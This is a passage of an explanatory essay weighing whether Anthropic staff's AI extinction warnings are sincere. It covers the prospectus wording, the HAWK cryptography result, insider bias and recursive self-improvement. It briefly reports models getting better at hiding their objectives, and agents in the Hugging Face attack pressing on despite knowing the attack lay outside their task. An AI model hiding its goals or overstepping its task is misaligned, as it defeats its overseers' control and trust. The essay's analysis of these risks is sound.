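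The model's later results supported Anthropic's description of it. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was a candidate for an American standard. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had spent two years looking for weaknesses in it. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing costs to find the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report. They had no reason to help Anthropic's marketing, so their reaction is better evidence of the model's ability than any statement from the company. The result justifies a warning about hacking, but it doesn't show that a model could or would kill everyone.

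About half of respondents to the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. These results may be consistent, since someone can distrust a seller in general but take seriously the seller's admission that the product is dangerous.

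None of this fully answers Serazio, who does not accuse Coxon of lying. Giving up shares shows that a person is sincere, but a sincere warning can still persuade investors that AI is powerful. Whether such warnings have helped the companies overall is uncertain, because they also encourage calls for a pause, investigations and lawsuits, risks that a company could avoid if it only wanted to advertise.

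### What Anthropic told investors

Two days after Coxon's resignation, *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), an article on the news site Semafor, asked how lawyers would describe the possibility of ending civilisation to potential shareholders, and called it "a doozy of a risk factor". Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares for months and, according to Anthropic (2026), had submitted a confidential draft to the regulator on 1 June. It published its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to investors, on 26 October. About 90 of the roughly 300 pages concerned risks.

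Anthropic mentioned extinction in its S-1 filing, but less directly than its staff had. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quote the main passages.

| Subject | Staff | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worried | "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (Hubinger) | "Concerns have been raised" inside the company and by others |
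| How likely a disaster is | Above 10% within a decade (Hubinger) | AI "could" pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards |
| Whether the company can prevent it | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger); only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Marks) | Safeguards "are incomplete" and may fail; measuring alignment may become harder |

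In the prospectus, Anthropic had to say only that some people had raised the concerns, not that it shared them. The condition about safeguards matters even more, because an investor could read it to mean that AI will be safe if the company takes suitable precautions, whereas Hubinger had written that nobody at Anthropic yet knew what precautions would be enough for a superintelligent system. A careful reader could infer much of this from other passages, where Anthropic acknowledged, for example, that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, that they now did part of its safety research, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

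The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and is very worried about it, thinks Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and tried to sound like a normal business. He also thinks it understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. He reads Anthropic's central business plan as recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki had called risky to race towards, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

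A company writing a prospectus has reasons both to mention a danger and to play it down. Investors can sue if it hides an important risk, so lawyers list almost everything that might go wrong. A mention of extinction is therefore weak evidence that the directors expect it. But the company also wants people to buy the shares, so it does not want to dwell on that risk. Careful wording may reflect the lawyers' habits more than an attempt to deceive.

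The wording nevertheless counts against the simplest version of the marketing charge. If Anthropic believed that fear of extinction would help sell shares, it had good reason to emphasise that fear in the document written to sell them. Instead, the document opened with faster economic growth and cures for disease, and mentioned extinction only in the risk section. This roughly fits Coxon's description, since staff sounded more alarmed than the company did when it had a great deal to lose. It does not entirely contradict Serazio's view, because Anthropic also called AI one of "the most consequential technologies in human history", and investors had already heard the warnings elsewhere.

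### Sincere and possibly mistaken

Even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, they may be wrong. Their belief is evidence of the danger only to the extent that they would be more likely to hold it if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 5% belief in the danger, then learns for certain that an insider sincerely believes in it. If 90% of insiders would believe in a real danger and 60% would believe in an imaginary one, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 7%. If just 10% would believe in an imaginary danger, it should rise to 32%.

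Anthropic's staff might be worried about AI whether or not it is dangerous. People who fear AI are more likely to apply to a company known for safety, and they then work with colleagues who agree with them, so their judgments are not independent. Marks remarked that senior staff are more concerned. They may know more, or they may have joined early because they were already worried.

Lambert, who considers Coxon genuine, bases this argument on his experience of the industry. He writes that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgment. Many of them bet on AI when few others did and turned out to be right, which Lambert thinks has made them too confident about what comes next. He thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but he takes seriously the risk of biological threats and of AI-assisted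 attacks on infrastructure.

Lambert disagrees with the insiders mainly about recursive self-improvement. They reason that progress is already fast, that it depends heavily on AI tools, and that those tools are superhuman in some fields, such as mathematics. They conclude that AI will increasingly improve itself until it surpasses people at everything that matters. Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". In his view, AI still lacks human creativity and intuition in many areas, and people still have to decide how a company builds its models and uses its computers, so each improvement would lead to smaller gains than the insiders expect. He also points out that nobody has yet seen the rapid, accumulating savings in size and cost that an explosion of progress would require.

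A reader of Lambert's newsletter objected that the attack on Hugging Face had already shown a serious loss of control, without any recursive self-improvement. According to the reader, investigators had found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task but rarely let this stop them. Lambert had already answered part of this objection by describing such agents as trying too hard to complete the work people had given them, which he finds reassuring. That tendency is less reassuring if someone gives a more capable system a badly worded or malicious instruction. Mitchell's point about OpenAI's poor security suggests that better precautions could have prevented this incident, but it does not show that they would stop a much more capable system.

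Later evidence has supported the insiders on the speed of progress. In November METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That month Anthropic also amended its prospectus to say that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. These findings make the strongest form of Lambert's doubts about self-improvement harder to defend, although the speedup could still level off. Hubinger's estimate also depends on whether researchers learn to control more capable systems in time and whether an uncontrolled system would kill everyone, neither of which METR measured.
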